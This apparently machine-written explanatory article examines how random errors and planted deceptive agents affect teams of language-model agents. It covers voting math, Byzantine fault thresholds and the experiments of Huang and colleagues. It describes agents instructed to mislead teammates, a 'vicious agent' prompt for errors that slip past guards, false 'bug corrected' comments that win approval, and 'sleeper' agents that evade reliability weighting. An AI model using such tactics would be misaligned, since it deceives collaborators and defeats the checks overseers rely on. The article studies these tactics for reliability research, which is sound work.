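# Random errors and deliberate deception in teams of language-model agents

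## Agent teams and the kinds of error put into them

An agent team is a group of language-model agents that exchange messages to produce a single answer or piece of work. Each agent is a language model that runs with standing instructions, keeps a record of what has happened and can often use tools, such as a program that executes code. Developers build teams to divide a large task among specialists and to have one agent check another's output. Mistakes can also spread through the messages, since each agent uses what its teammates send in its own work. Researchers study this by corrupting one member of the team, either by injecting mistakes at a set rate or by planting an agent that argues for a chosen falsehood.

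Suppose a user asks a team of three agents for a Python function that counts how many days in a list of temperatures were warmer than the day before. A coder writes the function and sends it to a tester. The tester reads it, perhaps runs it on a few lists, and reports what it found. A judge reads the code and the report and delivers the final version.

Commercial teams can be larger. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a guide to a feature of the company's AI programming tool, describes a lead agent that assigns work, teammates that claim items from a shared task list, and a mailbox for each agent. The software removes mailbox entries that do not fit the message format, but this check does not catch wrong claims in correctly formatted messages.

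### How a team reaches a result

In a chain of agents, each agent passes its work to the next, and the last agent's output is the result. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, call this structure linear. They distinguish it from flat teams, whose members all write to one another, and hierarchical teams, in which one member ranks above the others and collects their work. An agent late in a chain depends entirely on its predecessor unless the designer adds a second route for information. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, built one team in which the worker's evidence reaches the deciding agent both directly and through a verifier.

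In a vote, every agent gives an answer and the most popular answer wins. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, use this simple rule and three variants, in which agents rank the candidate answers, approve as many as they like, or divide up to 25 points among them. Agents may work alone or talk before they vote. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, let three agents discuss for three turns and then vote anonymously. If the vote is tied, the agents resume their discussion, and a tie after the fifth turn counts as a wrong answer. One bad member controls only its own ballot unless the agents talk first, in which case it may also change the others' ballots.

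In the third method, the agents take turns speaking, each reading what came before, and the last speaker's answer in the final turn becomes the team's answer. Becker and colleagues use this rule with three agents that always speak in the same order, so the third agent can put an error into the team's answer without persuading the others. They call the rule "consensus", but Kaesberg and colleagues use that word for a discussion that ends once more than half of the agents, more than 66% of them, or all of them agree. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of agent debates about legal questions, also uses "consensus" for agents that negotiate a shared conclusion, and contrasts this with votes that keep the lines of reasoning separate until the end.

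### What the error is and who sends it

A random error is a mistake whose place or content nobody chose in order to produce a particular wrong outcome. A targeted falsehood is false content that somebody chose because it leads the team to a particular wrong answer. These two terms describe the content of a message, and the next two describe its sender. An honest mistake is false content from an agent that follows its instructions and does not mean to mislead. A planted liar is an agent that experimenters instructed to mislead its teammates.

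An error can be random or targeted, and in either case the agent that sends it may be honest or deceptive. The coder may accidentally write a wrong loop bound, which is a random error and an honest mistake. It may also repeat, in good faith, a claim from a web page written to promote one wrong answer. That claim is a targeted falsehood, but the coder's message is still an honest mistake. Becker and colleagues call such teams "benign" because every agent follows the protocol and none aims to deceive.

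Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) give an example of a planted liar with a targeted falsehood in *When Truth Is Distributed*. Five agents each see part of a story in which an object moves from place to place, and together they have enough information to work out where it ended up. One agent that saw the last move has instructions to stop the group from finding out. In one version, it falsely claims in every round that the object later moved back to its previous location. If an honest teammate believes the claim and repeats it, the teammate is making an honest mistake. A liar can also work without aiming for a particular wrong answer, as when a coding agent has instructions to insert whatever bugs its teammates are least likely to notice.

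Experimenters mostly define a language model's intent by the instructions they give it. An agent told to mislead counts as a liar, and one told to solve the task counts as honest, whatever it writes. Teammates see only the agent's messages, not its instructions.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faulty agents from adversarial ones. A faulty agent follows the protocol but gets things wrong, while an adversarial agent may do anything, including sending different answers to different neighbours. The remaining agents cannot tell the two apart. Lee and colleagues note that a difference could show over time, because a faulty agent may correct itself after reading better answers. However, sticking to a wrong answer is weak evidence of lying, because an honest agent given a false document also has reason to do so.

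### One function with four corruptions

A correct version of the temperature function looks like this:

```python
def count_warmer_days(temps):
    count = 0
    for i in range(1, len(temps)):
        if temps[i] > temps[i - 1]:
            count += 1
    return count
```

Python numbers the items of a list from 0, so the loop starts at item 1 and compares each day with the one before. For the temperatures 10, 12, 11, 15 the function returns 2.

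The first corruption is a missing bracket in the loop line:

```python
    for i in range(1, len(temps):
```

This is a syntactic error, a mistake of form. Python cannot run the file, and a tester that tries to run it gets an error message that points to the fault.

The second leaves the code alone and adds an irrelevant remark to the coder's message:

```text
The function is below. The Celsius scale dates from 1842.
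```

The date is a century too late, but the task doesn't depend on it, so a judge that accepts the date still delivers a correct function.

The third is an off-by-one loop:

```python
    for i in range(2, len(temps)):
```

The function now skips the first pair of days. It runs without raising an error and returns 1 for the list above. This is a semantic error, meaning that the line is well formed but does the wrong thing. Some tests will not reveal it. For the temperatures 12, 10, 11, the faulty function and the correct one both return 1, because the skipped pair is a fall, which isn't counted anyway.

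The fourth is the same loop with a comment:

```python
    for i in range(2, len(temps)):  # checked: covers every pair of days
```

Python ignores comments, so the program behaves exactly as in the third version. The added comment is a second falsehood, a claim about the code that gives a reader a reason not to check it. Huang and colleagues include an example in which a faulty line has a comment that the bug has been corrected.

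Any of the four could come from an honest coder or from an agent planted to lie. The off-by-one loop is a random error if an experimenter's software picked that line at random and had it altered without aiming for a particular result. It is a targeted falsehood if someone wanted the count to come out too low.

### The dimensions along which errors differ

Rate is the dimension that experimenters control most directly, and it has two parts. The message error rate, written P_m, is the share of corrupted messages among all that an agent sends. The within-message error rate, P_e, is the share of corrupted lines or sentences inside one such message. Multiplying them gives the share of all lines that are wrong, if messages are of equal length. Take a coder that sends ten messages of twenty lines each:

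| P_m | P_e | Corrupted messages | Bad lines in each | Bad lines in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 8 of 200 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 2 | 8 of 200 |

Both rows have the same total, but in the second, twice as many messages need correction and each gives a reviewer fewer signs of trouble. This scale works poorly for a planted liar, which can send nine accurate messages and falsify the tenth, the one that settles the answer. A low rate is then a poor guide to the likely damage.

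An error is relevant if it bears on the answer, as the loop bound does and the wrong date for the Celsius scale does not. Truth and relevance vary separately, so Becker and colleagues give some honest agents misleading passages about the question and others false passages about something else.

Plausibility is how closely the error resembles what a correct message would contain. The off-by-one loop is much more plausible than the missing bracket. A falsehood can also be plausible because it is based on something true. In another deception that Yan and colleagues use, the liar presents a genuine but outdated report of the object's location as the latest news.

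An error may also appear once or recur in every round, and an agent other than the one that started it may repeat it. Whether errors agree with each other can change the result of a vote. Suppose three agents vote on a sum whose correct value is 42. If two of them are wrong and answer 40 and 41, the result is a three-way tie. If both answer 41, then 41 wins. Independent mistakes can produce different wrong answers, but two agents that read the same false document, or two liars with the same instructions, are more likely to give the same one.

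The sender's intent is the only dimension that the text of a message does not contain, but it affects the others. An agent told to mislead has reason to choose a relevant, plausible claim and repeat it. Replacing a source of random errors with a planted liar therefore tends to change several dimensions at once, so if accuracy falls further, the lying itself may not be the cause. To separate the effect of intent from the effect of the message, an experimenter has to hold the message fixed and vary the sender's instructions, or hold the instructions fixed and vary the message.

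### Where experimenters intervene

Errors can be introduced first through the agent's instructions. Huang and colleagues use AutoTransform, a tool that rewrites an agent's role description so that the agent still does its job but adds errors that are hard to spot. The agent then composes its own errors and can defend them when a teammate objects. Changed instructions can also cause errors without making any agent deceptive. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) also alter the instructions of agents that receive messages, for instance by telling one to "accept all input from Agent X as absolute truth", and they make the user's request vaguer, so that an order to sort by revenue becomes an order to organise the data appropriately.

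Experimenters can also change an agent's message in transit without changing the agent. AutoInject, the second tool from Huang and colleagues, alters a chosen share of the messages and a chosen share of the lines in each. Because the sender is unaltered, its next message may well contradict the altered one. Zhou and colleagues also intervene between sender and receiver. They drop, delay or replay messages, remove required fields, or change the content. Some of these faults change a message's meaning but leave it in a form the receiver can still process. Jia and colleagues add routing faults that keep the wording intact, such as returning a message to its sender or delivering it many times.

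The last place to put an error is the information an agent reads before it acts. Becker and colleagues add a passage to the prompt. *AgentCheck* (2026) sits between an agent and its tools and changes what a tool call returns. The agent remains honest but reasons from the false material, so it can pass the error to its teammates in its own words, with arguments to support it. A single experiment may use more than one of these places. *AEGIS* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) chooses at random between altering an agent's input before it acts and replacing its output afterwards.

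### Who writes the random errors

Most of the "random" errors in this literature are plausible mistakes rather than noise. AutoInject picks messages and lines at random, then gives each chosen line to a language model, along with the task and the type of error wanted, and the model writes the replacement. Huang and colleagues sorted 80 of the code errors that AutoInject produced. The largest group, with 23, concerned indexing and ranges, including off-by-one mistakes, and another 20 were calculation errors, both kinds of mistake that competent programmers make.

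Jia and colleagues separate the two processes. For errors of meaning, a second language model rewrites the text to "preserve surface coherence while corrupting underlying correctness". For errors of structure, an ordinary program removes brackets, breaks data types or cuts off part of the conversation history. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) comes closest to real noise. The experimenters flip two bits in one of the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. No one designs the resulting mistake or can predict whether it will take a recognizable form.

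There is a fair case for using a language model to write the errors, since agents' own mistakes are usually fluent too and garbled text would represent them poorly. However, findings about these errors may not apply to mechanical damage. The errors also resemble deliberate deception more than their label implies, especially when the model is told to be subtle.

Selecting which runs to keep can narrow the gap further. Kong and colleagues start with tasks that a team has solved, have a language model insert errors suited to the context, and keep only the runs in which the team then fails. This suits their purpose of training models to trace a failure to the agent responsible, but the collection cannot show how often teams recover because it leaves out the errors that teams repaired.

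## What theory predicts for silent, random and lying members

Suppose five agents vote, without talking beforehand, on a question with four possible answers. Each agent is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and the team succeeds if at least three agents vote for the right answer.

There are ten ways to choose which three agents are right, so the chance of exactly three correct votes is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.2048. The chance of four is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.4096, and the chance of five is 0.8⁵ = 0.3277. These add up to a 94.2% chance that the team is right. We next replace two of the five agents with faulty ones.

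If the two fall silent, the team takes the majority of the three remaining votes and needs only two correct ones. The chance of that is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896, or 89.6%. The loss is small because the team lowers its threshold from three correct votes to two. If it still required three, all the remaining agents would have to be right, and accuracy would drop to 51.2%.

If the two answer at random, each is right with probability 0.25. The team can then reach three correct votes in several ways:

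| Sound agents that are right | Random agents that must be right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 0.512 |
| 2 | at least one | 0.384 × 0.4375 = 0.168 |
| 1 | both | 0.096 × 0.0625 = 0.006 |

The total is 68.6%. Random voters do more harm than silent ones because their ballots keep the threshold at three but rarely help to reach it.

If the other two members are always wrong, the team succeeds only when all three sound agents are right, which has probability 0.8³ = 51.2%. To be wrong every time, a liar has to know the right answer or get a false one from somebody who does. The same calculation applies to an honest agent that trusts a false document.

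### Scattered and coordinated wrong votes

Which wrong answer the liars choose matters under plurality voting, where the answer with the most votes wins even if it has only two, but not under a three-vote threshold. Suppose that a random draw settles ties and that the sound agents' mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong answers.

With probability 0.384, two sound agents are right and the third is wrong. If the liars agree on one wrong answer, they give it two votes, as many as the right answer has. One time in three, the mistaken agent also picks the liars' answer, which then wins. Otherwise there is a tie, which the right answer wins half the time. The team's accuracy is therefore 0.512 + 0.384 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 64.0%.

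If the liars name two different wrong answers, neither can win without the mistaken agent's vote. One time in three that agent picks the remaining wrong answer and the right answer wins outright, and otherwise there is again a tie. Accuracy is then 0.512 + 0.384 × (1/3 + 1/3) = 76.8%. The same method gives the other figures for plurality voting:

| The two replaced members | Three correct votes needed (two of three if silent) | Plurality |
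|---|---|---|
| Sound, as before | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Silent | 89.6% | 91.7% |
| Random | 68.6% | 82.6% |
| Always wrong, on different answers | 51.2% | 76.8% |
| Always wrong, on the same answer | 51.2% | 64.0% |

Liars can therefore lower a plurality vote's accuracy by another 12.8 percentage points just by agreeing with each other. Honest agents can lower it as much if they share a misconception. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this "confabulation consensus" and traces it to overlapping training data, shared biases from alignment training and prompts that push agents towards the same answer.

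### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result about majority votes in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a choice between two options. All voters must have the same probability of being right, and it must exceed one half. Their successes must also be independent, meaning that knowing one voter was right doesn't change the probability that the others were. The probability that the majority is right then increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three voters, 94.2% with five and 98.8% with eleven.

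The limit follows from the law of large numbers. As the group grows, the share of correct votes approaches p, the probability that one voter is right. Since p is above one half, the share eventually is too. The argument also holds with four options if the team needs more than half of all votes, because then only the number of correct votes matters. Agents that guess among four options fail the competence condition, and a team of only such agents becomes less accurate as it grows.

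A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but it does not guarantee that their votes are independent. Anything that influences several voters at once, such as shared evidence, still makes them likely to be right or wrong together.

Suppose that 20% of questions are traps, perhaps because every agent reads the same misleading document. Each agent is right with probability 0.4 on a trap and 0.9 on any other question, which still averages 0.8. A team of five is right on 31.7% of traps and 99.1% of ordinary questions, or 85.7% overall. If the agents' errors were independent, the team would be right on 94.2%. Five is the best odd team size in this example. A very large team gets nearly every ordinary question right and nearly every trap wrong, so its accuracy falls back to about 80%, the same as a single agent's.

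Within each type of question these votes are independent, but on traps the agents are no longer competent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general tension between independence and competence. Votes become independent only if one holds fixed everything that influences several voters, and some of those circumstances are misleading, such as a witness who seems honest but lies. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more cautious theorem, in which large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. The encyclopedia's version requires competence to be above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below by that amount. The trap example violates this condition because competence is sometimes 0.4 but never 0.6.

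### Why adding agents stops helping

Let ρ be the average correlation between two agents' successes. It is 0 if the agents are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Count a correct vote as 1 and a wrong vote as 0, so that each vote has variance p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of N such variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal on average to ρp(1 − p). Dividing by N² gives the variance of the share of correct votes:

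p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

If ρ is 0, this variance shrinks towards zero as the team grows. If ρ is positive, it never falls below ρp(1 − p), because extra votes average out the agents' separate mistakes but not their shared ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) converts this into an effective number of voters, meaning how many independent voters would have the same variance. It equals N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) and cannot exceed 1/ρ. In the trap example ρ is 0.25, so 5 agents count as 2.5 independent voters, 20 agents as 3.5 and 100 agents as 3.9, with a limit of 4. Even if ρ is 0.1, a thousand agents count as about ten. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical study of how to organize unreliable problem-solvers, also concludes that correlation caps the gain from voting.

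The effective number measures variance, which does not determine accuracy. *The Ringelmann Effect* estimates accuracy from the effective number by assuming that the number of correct votes follows a bell curve. With p = 0.8 and four effective voters, this gives an accuracy of 93.3%, but a very large team in the trap example is right only 80% of the time. The approximation fails because the share of correct votes is usually near 0.9 or 0.4 and rarely in between.

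Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, instead assume that each agent's vote is determined by a hidden score, which depends partly on a factor common to all agents. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 and each agent is right 80% of the time, a majority vote is wrong on 11.7% of questions even with infinitely many agents. Li and Hai also found substantial positive correlations among 28 real language models.

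### Thresholds for crash and Byzantine faults

In distributed computing theory, the number of members a system needs to withstand any f faults depends on the type of fault. In a crash fault, a member falls silent. In a Byzantine fault, it may send anything, including different lies to different teammates.

In classical theory, a group needs at least 2f + 1 members to survive f crashes, so five members can survive two. Computers on a network often cannot distinguish a crashed member from a slow one, so a group of N has to act once N − f members have replied. Any two sets of members that make decisions must share at least one member, or the later set might have no record of the earlier decision. Two sets of N − f members are certain to overlap only if N is at least 2f + 1.

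If messages carry no signatures, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f Byzantine faults. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease explain why with the example of a commander who sends two lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. Loyal lieutenants must carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must carry out the order he sent. Suppose one of the three is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", but Lieutenant 2 reports receiving "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. Lieutenant 1 must attack, since the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey an order to retreat, so a treacherous commander can make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

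With a third lieutenant, each lieutenant can compare three reports of the order and follow the majority. Five members can therefore tolerate one Byzantine fault, but tolerating two requires seven. Unforgeable signatures remove this limit, because the lieutenants can show each other their signed orders and expose a commander who signed conflicting ones.

### What a trusted vote counter changes

A traitor in this story succeeds by telling different members different things. If every member sends one ballot to a trusted counter, which announces one result, the members cannot end up with different versions of the vote. Schneider's 1990 tutorial, *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, shows that 2f + 1 members are then enough to tolerate f Byzantine faults, because the f + 1 non-faulty members outvote the f faulty ones. If faulty members stop detectably and never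 send a wrong result, f + 1 members are enough, because any answer that arrives is correct.

Schneider points out that a single faulty vote counter can spoil the result, and suggests that whoever uses the result should count the votes. In an agent team, a few lines of ordinary code can count them reliably. A language model that reads the arguments and picks a winner is not a reliable counter, because a lying member may persuade it.

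With such a counter, a team of five should withstand two liars, yet the team in the five-voter example answered only 51.2% of questions correctly. The guarantee assumes that all sound members produce the same correct output. Lamport and colleagues note that majority voting relies on this assumption, which holds for working processors that run the same computation on the same input. But if three sound agents are each right 80% of the time, all three are right on only 0.8³ = 51.2% of questions. And if the input itself is false, a Byzantine protocol ensures only that every sound member uses the same false input.

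*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that teams of language-model agents often did better than the classical bound, in one case keeping consensus on school mathematics problems with six of seven members malicious. This is consistent with the theorem, because the bound covers the worst that traitors could do, while the experiment measured accuracy against particular malicious agents on particular questions. Language models can also solve a mathematics problem themselves, whereas a lieutenant in the generals problem can learn the order only from messages.

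### Whether model errors are crash faults

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, treat a language model's mistakes as crash faults. In their system, several agents carry out each small task and the most common answer wins. They argue that 2f + 1 agents are enough because models do not try to defeat the vote and their mistakes are diverse.

A mistaken member does more harm than a crashed one, however, because its vote is counted. In the five-voter example, the team is right 89.6% of the time with two silent members, 68.6% with two random ones and 51.2% with two that are always wrong. Lee and colleagues classify honest but mistaken agents as Byzantine. The figure of 2f + 1 is still correct for a system like that of Patel and colleagues if its vote counter works, but for the reason Schneider gives, which also applies to liars.

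The more serious weakness is the assumption that errors are independent. Patel and colleagues calculate that if independent agents are each wrong 5% of the time, a vote among five is wrong 0.116% of the time, and a vote among thirteen meets their target of 3.4 errors per million. To allow for correlation, they suppose that with probability ρ all agents are right or wrong together, and that otherwise they err independently. The vote's error rate is then (1 − ρ) times the independent rate, plus ρ times the error rate of one agent.

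They conclude from this formula that eleven agents could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but they mistakenly solved for 1 − ρ instead of ρ. Eleven agents miss the target even if they are independent, and thirteen meet it only if the correlation is below about 0.00005. With the correlation of 0.08 that they give for models from different families, the formula yields about 4,000 errors per million. Other patterns of correlation can produce more errors than the formula predicts. In the trap example, it predicts an error rate of 5% for a very large team, but the true rate is 20%. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error that all agents share.

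### Weighting votes by reliability

A team that knows how reliable its members are should not count their votes equally. Take a question with two options, A and B, that are equally likely at the start. Agent i is right with probability rᵢ, independently of the others. If A is correct, the agent votes for A with probability rᵢ, and if B is correct, it votes for A with probability 1 − rᵢ. By Bayes' rule, its vote for A multiplies the odds in favour of A by rᵢ / (1 − rᵢ), while a vote for B divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote has the weight

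log(rᵢ / (1 − rᵢ))

and the team should choose the option with the larger total. Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, attribute this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who published it in 1982.

With natural logarithms, an agent that is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39. An agent that is right half the time has a weight of log 1 = 0, so the team should ignore it. An agent that is right 20% of the time has a weight of −1.39, and its vote for A is evidence for B. On two-option questions, a simple majority of three agents at 80% and two at 20% is right 65.4% of the time. Ignoring the two weaker agents raises this to 89.6%, and reversing their votes raises it to 94.2%, the same as for five agents at 80%. A liar that is wrong every time is even more useful, since reversing its vote always gives the right answer.

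Weighting votes equally is best if all agents are equally reliable. If each agent is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 1 / (1 + (q/p)^d), where q = 1 − p and d is the winning margin, according to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026). For agents that are right 80% of the time, a 3–2 majority has only an 80% chance of being right, the same as one agent, while a 5–0 majority has a 99.9% chance.

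A known liar is less informative when there are more options, because rejecting its answer leaves several others. Suppose there are four options and an agent is right with probability r. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong answers, its weight is log(3r / (1 − r)), which is zero when it guesses at random (r = 0.25). An agent that is right 20% of the time has a weight of only −0.29, compared with 2.48 for one that is right 80% of the time.

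The rule works only if the team knows each agent's reliability and that reliability stays constant. Suppose each question has two options, and two liars tell the truth on nine questions out of ten and lie together on the tenth. Their records give each liar a weight of log 9 = 2.20, or 4.39 for the pair, while three sound agents at 80% have a combined weight of 4.16. On the tenth question the liars win even if all three sound agents are right, whereas with equal votes the team would be right 51.2% of the time. Over all ten questions, weighting reduces the team's accuracy from 94.4% to 90%. Part of this loss comes from treating the liars' votes as independent.

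Stan and Napoletano state the same limit for Bayesian Dialectical Argumentation, their method for estimating such weights from questions with known answers. The method can catch an unreliable agent only if the unreliability shows up in those questions, persists afterwards and stays with the same agent. It misses liars that behave well until the weights are set, which they call "sleepers", and agents that take turns lying.

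### Chains and checkers

In a chain of agents, there is no majority vote to correct a mistake. Suppose five agents work one after another, each gets its step right with probability 0.8, and any wrong step spoils the result. The chain succeeds 0.8⁵ = 32.8% of the time. If one agent instead picks at random among four options, the success rate falls to 10.2%, and if one always gets its step wrong, the rate falls to zero. A silent agent stops the chain, but the user can see that no answer has arrived.

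A checker between steps can limit the damage. *Odds Law* models a checker that accepts correct work with probability β and wrong work with probability α, so acceptance multiplies the odds that the work is correct by β/α. For example, if β is 0.8 and α is 0.2, work with an 80% chance of being correct has odds of 4 to 1 before the check and 16 to 1 after acceptance, which is a probability of 94.1%.

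For random errors, α is an average over the mistakes that happen to occur. A liar can look for the mistakes that the checker is most likely to miss, so α becomes the highest rate the liar can find. If it finds errors that the checker accepts as often as correct work, β/α is 1 and acceptance carries no information. According to *Odds Law*, a proof checker resists this search because it has a fixed limit on how often it accepts false results, but learned judges often do not. A team that judges each message on its content, as in Lee and colleagues' Self-Anchored Consensus, can catch a sleeper without a record of past reliability, but only if the sleeper cannot fool its judges.

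## Experiments that inject errors at a controlled rate

The calculations so far assumed an error rate for each agent. To measure how errors affect a working team, experimenters insert a known amount of them into its messages and count the tasks it still solves. Huang and colleagues posted the founding study of this kind in 2024 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Their main experiments use OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Far stronger models have since replaced these, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current teams.

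### Two tools for producing errors

AutoInject selects each of an agent's messages with probability P_m. In a selected message, a language model rewrites a share P_e of the lines or sentences so that they contain either semantic or syntactic errors. By default P_m is 1.0, P_e is 0.2 and the errors are semantic, so every message has errors in about a fifth of its lines. In a task where agents judge which of two chatbots gave the better answer, the rewriting model reverses the meaning of a sentence, for example by turning praise of ChatGPT's answer into criticism. Because there are only two chatbots to choose from, this "random" error is close to a targeted falsehood.

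AutoTransform instead rewrites the agent's role description, adding a list of ways to get the task wrong without teammates noticing. Its prompt calls for a "vicious agent" whose subtle errors will get past "guards". The resulting agent deliberately deceives its teammates, and AutoTransform has no setting that reliably controls how often the agent makes errors.

### Six teams and four tasks

Huang and colleagues corrupted one agent at a time and did not warn its teammates. They used six existing systems:

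| System | Structure | Agents | Corrupted agent | Agent that delivers the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 5 | Code engineer | Test engineer |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 3 | Coder | Tester |
| Camel | Flat | 2 | Assistant | User |
| SPP | Flat | 2 to 5 | Programmer | AI assistant |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 3 | Debater | Judge |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 4 | Solver | Critic |

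The "User" in Camel is also a language model, and SPP is a single model that plays several roles. All six systems wrote code for the 164 Python problems in the HumanEval test. Four also answered 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, translated 100 ambiguous Chinese sentences and made 80 comparisons of chatbot responses.

Across both tools and both models, the teams lost an average of 22.6 points out of 100 on code, 9.9 on arithmetic, 5.4 on the comparisons and 4.7 on translation. Huang and colleagues attribute this order to the greater rigour that code and arithmetic require. The scoring probably contributes too, because a program with one wrong line usually fails outright, while a translation with one wrong word still gets most of the points.

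Teammates reduced the harm from injected errors. A single GPT-3.5 agent solved 58.4% of the coding problems without injected errors and 15.2% after AutoInject altered its output, a loss of 43.2 points. The six GPT-3.5 teams fell from 64.7% to 39.1%, a loss of 25.6 points.

### Accuracy as the error rate rises

The same six teams also solved the coding problems at several combinations of the two rates, with semantic errors throughout. These are the average percentages of problems solved, against 64.7% without errors:

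| | P_e = 0.2 | P_e = 0.4 | P_e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P_m = 0.2 | 60.6 | 53.1 | 53.8 |
| P_m = 0.4 | 52.9 | not tested | not tested |
| P_m = 0.6 | 47.5 | not tested | not tested |
| P_m = 1.0 | 39.1 | 29.9 | 22.8 |

(The paper prints an average of 48.4 for P_m = 1.0 and P_e = 0.2, but the six scores beside it average 39.1.)

Accuracy falls almost linearly as the share of corrupted messages rises. Suppose each task depends on one message, which is corrupted with probability P_m. Accuracy would then be (1 − P_m) × 64.7 + P_m × 39.1, or 59.6%, 54.5% and 49.4% at the three intermediate rates. The measured values are all within two percentage points of these predictions. Real teams exchange several messages per task, so this is only a rough description, but the results show no sudden collapse beyond a critical rate.

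Errors within a message follow a different curve, with each increase doing less additional damage. When every message is corrupted, altering 20% of the lines lowers performance by 25.6 points. Going from 20% to 40% lowers it by another 9.3 points, and going from 40% to 60% by another 7.1. A single bug can make a function fail, so additional bugs are often added to code that is already broken.

Huang and colleagues conclude that corrupting more messages does more harm than putting more errors in each one. The fairest test compares settings with the same total share of bad lines. When 8% of all lines were bad, the average scores were almost equal, at 52.9% with more corrupted messages and 53.1% with more errors in each. At 12%, they were 47.5% and 53.8%. In both comparisons, five of the six teams did worse with more corrupted messages. The averages at 8% were close because Self-collaboration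 did much better with more corrupted messages, scoring 65.9% against 39.0%.

More errors improved the results of three systems. With P_m at 0.2, raising P_e from 0.4 to 0.6 added 4.3 points for MetaGPT and 2.4 each for Self-collaboration and MAD. Huang and colleagues attribute the gains to errors becoming so noticeable that teammates asked for corrections. The gains are only seven, four and four problems out of 164, so they could be due to chance. When every message was corrupted, the same increase in P_e lowered all six scores. This fits the explanation, because asking for a correction helps only if the reply arrives intact, and in this setting AutoInject corrupts every reply.

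A second faulty agent lowers accuracy further. With no injected errors, AgentVerse solved 28% of the arithmetic questions. It solved 20% when AutoInject altered the solver's messages, 14% when it altered both the solver's and the critic's, and 12% when it altered the solver's and the planner's. The test had only 50 questions, so the last two results differ by one question.

### Semantic errors, syntactic errors and a false comment

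At the default error rates, the teams solved 47.8% of the coding problems with syntactic errors and 39.1% with semantic errors. Much of that gap comes from Self-collaboration, which solved 75.6% with syntactic errors and 40.9% with semantic ones. It uses a compiler, a program that rejects code containing syntactic errors. Excluding Self-collaboration, the gap shrinks from 8.6 points to 3.4. In SPP and AgentVerse, syntactic errors lowered performance by about six points more than semantic ones did. The visibility of syntactic errors therefore helps a team only if something in the team reacts to them.

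In one example from the study, a faulty coding agent writes a function that should report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero, but the function returns "False" where it should return "True". A teammate points out a bug in that line. The coder sends the same line back with a comment saying it has corrected the bug, and the teammate approves the code. The count of corrupted lines captures little of the comment's effect. According to Huang and colleagues, such comments can mislead all six systems, and AutoTransform exploits this. They do not measure how often such comments work.

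### When an injected error helps

MAD, Camel and AgentVerse sometimes scored higher with injected errors than without. The largest gain was 12.1%, for MAD with GPT-3.5 on the task of comparing chatbot answers. Correcting an injected error can fix an existing one too. In one case, a Camel agent wrote a Fibonacci function that contained a mistake, and AutoInject added another. A teammate noticed only the added mistake and asked for a correction, but the rewrite fixed both. A disruptive message may also help debaters that share a model and have begun to repeat themselves.

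Prompting a revision is a gamble, however, because the team may spoil a correct answer. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) contains a simple formula for the outcome. Let ε be the share of wrong answers before the revision, c the probability that the revision spoils a right answer and r the probability that it repairs a wrong one. The share of wrong answers afterwards is

ε + (1 − ε)c − εr

so revision helps only if εr is greater than (1 − ε)c, which means that ε must exceed c / (c + r). If c is 0.05 and r is 0.25, this threshold is about 17%. A team that starts with 40% wrong answers improves to 33%, while a team that starts with 10% gets worse, reaching 12%. The injected errors that helped may have done so partly because these teams had many existing mistakes to repair. The GPT-3.5 teams, for instance, got fewer than half of the chatbot comparisons right without any injected errors.

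### Why the two tools do not isolate intent

AutoInject corrupts the messages of an honest agent, while AutoTransform makes the agent itself deceptive. The difference between their results may not reflect intent alone, because it varied with the model. With GPT-3.5, the average loss was 12.12 points under AutoInject and 11.42 under AutoTransform. With GPT-4o, the losses were 11.28 and 18.22 points, respectively. Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 agents lost track of their harmful instructions as conversations grew longer and did what teammates asked, whereas GPT-4o agents kept following the harmful instructions.

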